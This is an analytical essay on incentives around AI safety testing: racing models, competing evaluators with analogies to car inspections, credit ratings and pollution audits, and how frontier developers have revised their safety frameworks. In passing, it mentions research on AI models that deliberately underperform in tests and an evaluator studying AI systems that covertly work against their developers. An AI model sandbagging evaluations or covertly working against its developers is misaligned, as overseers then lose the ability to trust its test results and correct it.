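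If each developer learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the delay is short, both eventually stop, and on average they overshoot the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when each developer thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop.

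Faster news has a drawback when developers distrust each other. It reduces what a developer loses by stopping first, because the rival soon finds out, but it also reduces what a developer loses by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Improving monitoring can therefore remove an equilibrium in which both stop early, until further improvement restores it.

A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets developers pause and resume. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced system is ahead of a "safety threshold". This threshold is the state of safety knowledge, not the pass mark of a test, and it rises at a fixed rate whatever the developers do.

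Suppose profits grow 10% a year when both developers race, and safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. If they slow down to match it, profits grow 5% a year instead. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster, both would earn more by slowing down whenever that risk was above 5% a year.

The developers don't necessarily do what is best for the pair. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The outcome can still be bad when the danger is low, because developers that never stop racing remain exposed to it.

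Keeping pace is also harder if developers can hide their most capable systems until release, because one developer can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both papers assume that developers already know the danger, but in practice they would have to learn it from tests.

### Warnings that developers don't act on

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* comes closer to modeling the choice of a test threshold. Two developers each have a private system that produces evidence of an approaching danger. Each developer decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

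Each developer sets its threshold for acting on risk too high because it fears losing its place in the race. Suppose, for illustration, that each acts only if its evidence implies at least a 60% chance of disaster, although both would gain from acting together at 20%. If both see evidence of a 40% chance, neither acts. As with a capability trigger, a higher threshold makes the test easier to pass.

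Sharing evidence of danger may not help, because the developer that receives it may suspect its rival of exaggerating to slow it down, especially if the rival shares only its most alarming results. A warning is most credible when the recipient could almost verify the evidence itself.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) describes a different problem with verification. A developer must have observed a dangerous ability to prove that it exists, so a verified warning also shows rivals how far the developer's research has progressed. If the evidence points to a strong enough competitive threat, a rival will sometimes respond by investing sooner. Paying developers to report dangers produces more warnings, but also makes each warning more likely to speed up a rival. A confidential reporting channel can greatly reduce this effect.

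*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Developers might revise their estimates of the damage, but each would still lose by letting the other finish first. The disaster would matter mainly if it led governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose, for instance through liability law.

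These three papers show that even a good test may not delay a release if the delay would set back only the developer that runs the test. None of them shows that AI developers have ignored warnings for the reasons described above.

### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired people in a simplified race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

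The player in front won the prize but could then suffer a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, which lists the payoffs. The prize was 100, and players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 per round. If there was a setback, the winner lost everything, while the loser kept its earnings from the rounds.

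These payoffs strongly reward a small lead. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, they tie and receive 59 each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 when the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 when it is 90%.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The small difference between 103 and 99 may partly explain the first result.

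The other findings come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled after an opponent chose Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind affects players' choices is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that ignored players' first choices (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being further behind was to lower the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

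The experiment also leaves out harm to others, since only a winner could suffer a setback, and only because of their own choices. It is therefore relevant to the effect of competing on speed, but not to that of shifting harm to the public. Players also had no test to run or skip.

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in races with two to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabeling its answers could change its later choices, even though the rules were the same.

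Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could differ greatly in how they responded to an opponent or to falling behind. In the larger races, how a model's rank related to its choices depended on the model and the personality the prompt gave it. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, so the results don't confirm the prediction that players are more reckless in larger races. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

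## When evaluators compete for developers' business

Suppose A and B must each hire an outside evaluator instead of writing their own tests. Two evaluators want the work and charge the same fee. One passes 60% of the systems it tests and the other passes 70%. The bank sees only that a system passed an independent evaluation.

A and B both hire the second evaluator, because they care only about passing. The first gets no clients until it passes more than 70% of systems, and the second then has to pass even more. Either evaluator can pass more systems without falsifying results, by cutting the token budget, allowing fewer attempts or accepting a wider margin of error. If nothing stops them, both evaluators end up passing every system, and the bank learns as little as it did when developers chose their own tests in secret. An evaluator that charges no fee can face the same pressure if it needs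 developers' permission to test their models.

Evaluators stop loosening their standards sooner if the bank knows how strict each one is. In Lerner and Tirole's model, the sponsor picks the most lenient certifier that users still trust, so an even more lenient evaluator would attract no business because its approval wouldn't persuade users.

### What a reputation is worth

A bank that can't observe how strict an evaluator is may still learn this over time, as systems that passed turn out to be safe or unsafe. Say a strict evaluator could earn an extra $0.5 million this year by making its test easier. The bank would have a 20% chance of finding out, in which case the evaluator would lose all its future profits, worth $4 million. The expected loss of $0.8 million is larger than the gain, so the evaluator stays strict.

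If a rival enters and takes half of the future business, the evaluator has only $2 million to lose. Its expected loss falls to $0.4 million, so the easier test is more profitable. The rival probably also raises the short-term cost of strictness, because clients can now switch evaluators. Slow feedback has a similar effect. If it lowers the chance of discovery from 20% to 10%, the easier test is more profitable even without a rival.

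*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) applies this reasoning to agencies that rate companies' bonds. Defaults are rare and can come many years after a rating, so investors are slow to discover that an agency has lowered its standards. Evaluations of rare, severe AI risks may have the same problem.

Becker and Milbourn also cite a theory in which competition strengthens reputation, because customers can punish a bad supplier only if they can switch to another. But an evaluator's customer is the developer, which has no reason to leave a lenient evaluator until the bank stops believing that evaluator's results. Reputation therefore keeps evaluators strict only to the extent that the bank notices leniency and acts on it.

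### Accuracy and difficulty

*Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2026) studies two identical organisations, such as colleges or employers, that compete for candidates. Each announces a pass-fail test and how often it will accept candidates who pass and candidates who fail. Candidates know how good they are and care only about being accepted. They see both announcements and apply to one organisation. Each organisation gains from accepting good candidates and loses from accepting bad ones. In the basic version, each has room for everyone.

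Hancart separates "stringency" into two properties, accuracy and difficulty. Making a test more accurate makes a pass better news about the candidate and a fail worse news. Making it more difficult also makes a pass better news, but makes a fail less damning. Both properties are defined using the ratio of a better candidate's chance of a given result to a worse candidate's chance of the same result. Higher accuracy raises this ratio for a pass and lowers it for a fail, while higher difficulty raises it for both.

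For example, suppose 100 of 300 candidates are strong and 200 are weak, so an untested candidate has a 33% chance of being strong.

| Test | Strong candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass | Chance of being strong after a pass | Chance of being strong after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 80% | 50% | 44% | 17% |
| Easy | 90% | 40% | 53% | 8% |
| Difficult | 60% | 10% | 75% | 18% |

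The last two columns are further apart for the easy test than for the inaccurate one, so the easy test is more accurate. Switching from the easy test to the difficult one raises the values in both columns, as raising the threshold did in the earlier contests.

### Why competition favours the easy test

Suppose a strong candidate is worth 1 to an organisation and a weak one is worth −1. An organisation without a rival would choose the difficult test and accept everyone who passed. It would get 60 strong candidates and 20 weak ones, for a gain of 40, compared with only 10 from the easy test.

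Two competing organisations can't keep those gains. As long as they make a profit, either can win all the candidates by accepting slightly more of those who fail, so both accept more until profits reach zero. With the difficult test, this happens when they accept 29% of those who fail. A strong candidate then has a 71% chance of getting in, and a weak one 36%.

One organisation can now switch to the easy test and accept 85% of those who pass. This gives strong candidates a 76.5% chance of being accepted, which is better than at the rival, and weak candidates a 34% chance, which is worse. Only strong candidates move to the organisation, so it makes a profit.

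An organisation would not gain from the opposite move, switching from the easy test to the difficult one. If both organisations use the easy test, profits reach zero when they accept 9% of those who fail, which gives strong candidates a 91% chance of acceptance and weak ones 45%. To offer strong candidates the same 91% chance with the difficult test, an organisation would have to accept 77% of those who fail it. Weak candidates fail it most often, so they would benefit most. Their chance would rise to about 80%, and the organisation would lose money.

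Strong candidates also prefer accurate tests, which are better at telling them apart from weak ones. Hancart proves that, when a full range of tests is available, the organisations in the only symmetric equilibrium use the most accurate test at the lowest difficulty that still gives useful information. If the range is rich enough, the average candidate who passes is only just worth accepting. Hancart calls this "maximal but misguided learning". The organisations become very good at identifying bad candidates but learn little about those who pass, and they earn no more than they would without tests.

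This applies when the average untested candidate isn't worth accepting. Otherwise, both organisations accept everyone. If the pool of candidates improves, the equilibrium test gets easier. If testing technology improves, the average chance of acceptance rises. If evaluators competed in this way, a better science of AI evaluation could therefore lead to more passes.

The result also depends on limits on the kinds of test available. If organisations can design any test, there is an equilibrium in which both use the test a monopolist would choose, which reveals exactly whether each candidate is worth accepting.

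### When the difficult test wins

Limited places can reverse the result. Suppose each organisation has room for only ten candidates. Even with the difficult test, 80 of the 300 candidates would pass, so neither organisation needs more applicants or has any reason to accept those who fail. If both use the difficult test, each fills its places with an average of 7.5 strong candidates and 2.5 weak ones.

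An organisation that switched to the easy test would get about 5.3 strong candidates if its applicants were typical of the pool. It would actually get fewer, because the easy test appeals more to weak candidates, quadrupling their chance of passing but raising a strong candidate's chance by only half. Hancart shows that when candidates who pass always outnumber the places, there is an equilibrium in which both organisations use the most difficult test.

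Limited places can also lead two identical organisations to choose different tests. Under some conditions, one uses a more accurate or more difficult test and attracts all the strong candidates and some of the weak ones, while the other gets only weak candidates. One of Hancart's conditions is that even weak candidates are worth accepting.

Competing on pay has a similar effect, even with unlimited places. Suppose both organisations use the easy test and spend all their gains on wages, which come to about 0.06 for each candidate who passes. One then switches to the difficult test and offers 0.2. Strong candidates move to it because their expected wage is 0.12 there, compared with 0.053 at the rival. Weak candidates stay with the rival, where they expect 0.024 instead of 0.020.

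In any symmetric equilibrium with wage offers, the organisations use the most difficult test and accept only those who pass. Hancart doesn't prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Both variations hold accuracy fixed, so they concern difficulty alone.

### From admissions to AI evaluators

Hancart suggests that the model can also describe competing certifiers. The closest example is university programmes that attract students partly by offering a good chance of graduating, and care about both the number and the quality of their graduates. For AI, developers choosing where to have their systems tested would take the place of the students.

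The model partly fits AI developers, who want to pass, know a fair amount about their own systems and may have time for only one outside evaluation. But a college in the model suffers when it accepts a bad candidate, which stops it from making its test even easier. An evaluator that depends on fees gains from every client, while the harm from an unsafe system falls mostly on others. Unless mistakes hurt the evaluator too, through its reputation or legal liability, its test could become easier than the model predicts.

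The result for limited places applies poorly to AI evaluators. The model limits how many candidates an organisation can accept. A staff shortage may limit how many systems an evaluator can test, but it doesn't limit how many of those systems can pass. Excess demand would still help in a simpler way, because an evaluator with more requests than it can handle has less to fear from losing a client.

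Wage offers are a better analogy. If the bank pays more for a system that has passed a demanding evaluation, the higher price works like a higher wage. A developer with a safe system would then accept a greater risk of failing the evaluation. The higher price has this effect only if the bank knows which evaluators are demanding.

### Emissions tests in New York

Car inspections in New York State show how testers compete when the price of a test is fixed. The state licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to run emissions tests, and sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Car owners choose the station and pay for the test. The state writes the rules and sees the result, but it usually can't see whether a mechanic erased a car's stored fault codes before the test.

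In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests done at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They estimated how a car's chance of passing changed with the number of other stations within 0.2 miles, controlling for the area, the year, and the car's make, model, age and mileage.

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra nearby station |
|---|---|
| All cars and stations | +0.09 percentage points |
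| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

About 93% of cars passed, so an increase of 0.09 percentage points means that just over 1% of the cars that would otherwise fail passed instead. The first rival had about three times this average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

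The best evidence that stations were cheating is that competition raised pass rates only for older cars, on which erasing the fault codes was more likely to produce a false pass. After a mechanic erases the codes, some of the car's self-checks show as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars built before 2001 but only one for newer cars.

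Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisations' vehicles, such as those of city governments and utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of stations nearby. Ordinary stations could lose business by failing cars, since a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year.

The effect persisted despite the threat of punishment. In 2010, New York audited stations nearly 7,000 times, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

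Stations don't choose their locations at random, so some unmeasured difference between areas could still have influenced the results. But it would have to affect older cars and ordinary stations, and not newer cars or fleet stations. Because owners paid a fixed price everywhere, the study comes close to isolating the effect of competition when the tested party pays. It can't show how strict the same stations would have been if the state had chosen and paid them. Fixed prices may also have increased the pressure to be lenient, since stations couldn't attract customers with discounts.

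### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Companies pay rating agencies to rate their bonds, and investors see the ratings for free. Investors can compare a rating with the company's accounts and the bond's market price, but they can't directly see how strict the agency was.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating market. Their competitor Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about one in three by 2007. Fitch's share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare them.

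Where Fitch's share was higher, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted defaults less well. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low (the 25th percentile), companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high (the 75th percentile), they were only 2.2 times as likely.

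Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Fitch's growth wasn't related to an industry's profitability or its demand for debt. Accounting ratios predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large share, so defaults hadn't become harder to predict. Companies also couldn't avoid a bad rating from Moody's or S&P by hiring another agency, because both rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn therefore think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

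However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for differences that stay constant over time, so the dispute is probably about whether something else changed in the industries where Fitch grew. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a later study of government debt ratings, describes earlier findings on competition as inconclusive. The case against competition is therefore weaker for credit ratings than for car inspections.

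Issuers paid for ratings throughout the period, so neither side's results show what would happen if someone else paid. Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, argues that competition was working as it normally does, by giving paying customers what they want, which for issuers is high ratings rather than accurate ones.

Research on stock analysts, which Becker and Milbourn cite as a contrast, fits this argument. It found that competition had good effects among analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out who was right. Competition sometimes helps among rating agencies too. Becker and Milbourn report that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best.

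### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. Factories there with high pollution potential must submit an annual audit to the state regulator, and they normally hire and pay the auditor themselves. The regulator sees the pollution readings but cannot see whether the auditor actually took them.

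The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the required measurements.

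Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran the trial with the regulator for two years. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
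- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

At the other plants, where the old system continued, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate air pollution, they reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range.

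The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations at plants under the reformed one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, though these figures depend on strong assumptions.

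The trial can't show how much each reform contributed, because every reformed plant got all of them. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depended on one another. Without the repeat readings, auditors could have kept the higher fee and continued to invent results. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with the readings. Related work by the same team found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even under the old system.

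The trial therefore measured the combined effect of changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. It doesn't show the effect of having more or fewer auditors, because auditors couldn't compete for the plants under the reform. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, typically within ten days. Two teams testing an AI model may get different results because they elicit its abilities differently, so if a second evaluator found more danger than the first, that wouldn't by itself prove that the first had been lenient.

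## How AI developers have set and changed their own thresholds

New York State wrote the rules for its car inspections, and Gujarat had legal limits on pollution, so lenient testers there could distort the results but couldn't change the standards. AI developers mostly write their own standards too. They publish them in frontier safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, the capability level at which each becomes serious, and what the developer will do when a model reaches that level.

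### The frameworks in force

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release one without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model could open new routes to such harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides. When OpenAI added a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

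Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two lists for each threshold, one of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and one of measures it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold is AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to apply its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably require security near the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

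Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic's board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also starts from capability levels that call for extra safeguards. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, prepares plans to reduce the risk at those levels and involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment.

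At all three companies, insiders set the thresholds, decide whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite them, so none of these frameworks is a commitment in the game theorist's sense. Anthropic, for example, has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. But the companies publish their revisions, so a judge can at least see when a written threshold changes.

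### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 update added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

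These conditions suggest an argument about added risk. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. The press report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) instead interpreted the change as a sign of growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's text ties its safeguards to a rival's conduct, but that doesn't show why OpenAI wanted the clause.

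The clause could keep both developers strict or lead both to weaken their safeguards. Suppose B can earn an extra $100 million a month by releasing a risky system while A keeps its strict safeguards, and that the release exposes B to $500 million in expected legal costs. If A never adjusts and B's advantage lasts a year, B gains $1.2 billion, which more than covers the legal costs. If A would loosen its own safeguards after three months and end that advantage, B gains only $300 million and is better off keeping its safeguards. A's threat to loosen can therefore keep both developers strict, provided B believes it and cares about the money. If B releases the system anyway and A follows through, the public faces two weakly protected systems instead of one. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable".

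Google DeepMind included a broader condition in Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025. It warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations across the field adopted similar ones.

Before the same update, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025), and experts disagreed about the new version. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new rule also requires safeguards for a High model, so how much the rule changed depends on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it must be that safeguards work. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules, and added research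 on other dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

### Anthropic gives up its unilateral promise

Anthropic's change in February 2026 was larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, this meant Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

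Version 3.0 replaced that promise with the two lists. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed the rule in anticipation of this situation, which it says has not yet arisen.

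Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes its promise to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also says it has made commitments for cases where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations. A developer loses least by holding back in these two situations, because its rivals are either far behind or also being careful. The promise is weakest in a close race against careless rivals, where the models of racing predict the most pressure to cut tests short.

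Axios called this a narrowing of the conditions for delay. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives" and blamed the companies for stalling laws that might have restrained everyone. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the old promise was never as firm as it looked, since Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't adopt similar commitments.

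Anthropic fears that a developer pausing alone would make the world less safe, and this is harder to settle. In Gan's scenario, restraint by a single developer lowered the risk. But Gan's three developers are equally careful, and Anthropic's argument holds only if the developer that pauses is more careful than those that continue.

Anthropic gives its rivals' likely behaviour as the reason for this revision. Tegmark goes further and claims that the company gave in to commercial incentives. The published text is compatible with both a sincere worry about safety and a wish to stay ahead of its rivals.

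### Thresholds tightened or triggered early

Some revisions have made the rules stricter. Writing for Google DeepMind, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Version 3.0 of its framework would cover more risks. According to the analysis of Version 3.1, the company then raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them.

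Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research gives the most detailed view of how a developer decides where to set one. Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly include automation and would make even faster progress likely.

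Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If capabilities normally grow in a year as if Anthropic had scaled up its resources ninefold, doubling the speed would mean growing as if it had scaled them up 81-fold (9 × 9). Progress must also be twice as fast as the higher of two rates, the one Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If it expected 1 unit of progress a year but had once sustained 1.2, the threshold would be 2.4 units instead of 2. Using the higher baseline would therefore raise the threshold by a fifth, making the test harder to trigger.

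Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

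Most of METR's team then estimated that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). One benchmark index gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. These ranges extend well above and below the threshold of 2, so the decision depended on judgment.

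On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock market launch, the company declared that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner also argues that acting on expectations makes sense here, since a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened.

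This is evidence against a simple drift towards leniency, because Anthropic could have waited for clearer data and didn't. But crossing the threshold has milder consequences than crossing one did under the old policy, and Anthropic doesn't have to stop development. It plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment more systematically and report on the results. In the pass-fail contest with visible thresholds, developers chose harder tests when failing had milder consequences, and they may also be readier to admit a failure when that is so. By weakening the consequences in February, Anthropic may have made it easier to say in November, before the data was clear, that it had crossed the threshold. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose what it knows. Both explanations are guesses about motive, and one decision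 isn't enough to show whether either is right or Anthropic was just being cautious.

### Less time for each test

A test's stringency depends on the time allowed for testing as well as the written threshold, and the evidence on testing time points more consistently towards leniency. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run safety tests that had previously taken months. OpenAI's description of its testing later that month partly explains the change. The company said it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up with this "faster cadence" alongside slower studies by experts.

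More frequent releases shorten each test even if total testing time stays the same. A developer that spends 12 weeks a year on testing can give six weeks to each of two releases but only one week to each of twelve. One week may be enough if the twelfth model differs little from the eleventh, and automation lets testers do more in a day. But neither helps much with elicitation that needs people to study a model's failures and try again, which Charnock and colleagues think short testing windows rule out. Testers' complaints in mid-2026 suggest that the time pressure hasn't eased since.

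There is good evidence that some tests got shorter and some evidence that shorter tests miss things, but nobody has shown that a developer shortened a test in order to pass it.

### Why pass rates can't settle it

Counting how many models pass may not show whether developers have made their tests easier. Bertola (2025), in *Equilibrium Failure Rates in Tests of Endogenous Competence*, shows that people who gain something by passing an imperfect test adjust how well they prepare, so a higher threshold can produce better-prepared candidates and the same number of failures.

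The reasoning takes a few lines. Let c be a developer's competence, here the safety of its system in points on an absolute scale, and θ the threshold on the same scale. The system's score is c plus a random error, and the system passes if the score is at least θ. Passing is worth P, and each extra point of competence costs κ. One more point raises the chance of passing by f(θ − c), where f is the density of the error. The developer improves its system until the last point just pays for itself:

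P × f(θ − c) = κ.

This equation includes only the gap between the threshold θ and competence c. If the threshold rises by ten points, the developer adds ten points of competence, and its system fails as often as before.

Suppose passing is worth $50 million, each point costs $1 million, and the errors follow a bell curve. The system starts at zero points, before any safety work.

| Typical test error (standard deviation) | Competence chosen if θ = 10 | Competence chosen if θ = 20 | Failure rate in both cases |
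|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18.3 | 28.3 | 5% |
| 10 points | 21.8 | 31.8 | 12% |
| 15 points | 21.3 | 31.3 | 23% |

Doubling the threshold does nothing to the failure rate, while tripling the error more than quadruples it. Bertola likewise finds that failure rates depend much more on a test's precision than on its threshold. (There is a limit. With an error of 10 points, a threshold above about 32 would cost more to meet than passing is worth, and the developer would give up and almost always fail.)

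A higher threshold leaves the failure rate unchanged only if each additional point of competence takes the same effort to gain. If each point takes more effort than the last, a higher threshold raises the failure rate somewhat. The increase is smaller if passing a harder test earns a bigger reward, as it plausibly does when the judge can see how hard the test is.

In the contests between A and B, the two systems' quality was fixed, so a pass rate of 80% meant a threshold of 0.2. Once developers can improve their systems, the same pass rate could result from an easy test or from a hard one they had prepared for. High pass rates could indicate leniency in the New York study because it compared similar cars at different stations. The equivalent for AI is to give one model an easy and a hard version of the same test, as OpenAI and SecureBio did between them with o3 in virology.

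Dangerous abilities complicate Bertola's result because developers often want the abilities being tested. A company will be reluctant to make its model worse at finding software flaws just to stay below a cyber threshold. Models may therefore fail more often because they have become more capable. OpenAI's recent models reached High in two categories, but this doesn't show that its tests have become stricter, and a run of passes wouldn't show that they had become easier.

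### Assessors inside the companies

If outsiders can't judge stringency from thresholds or pass rates, someone has to look at how a developer runs its tests. In September 2026, frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to their training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research is itself an evaluator that specialises in AI systems that covertly work against their developers.

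Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It started with METR, six of whose employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

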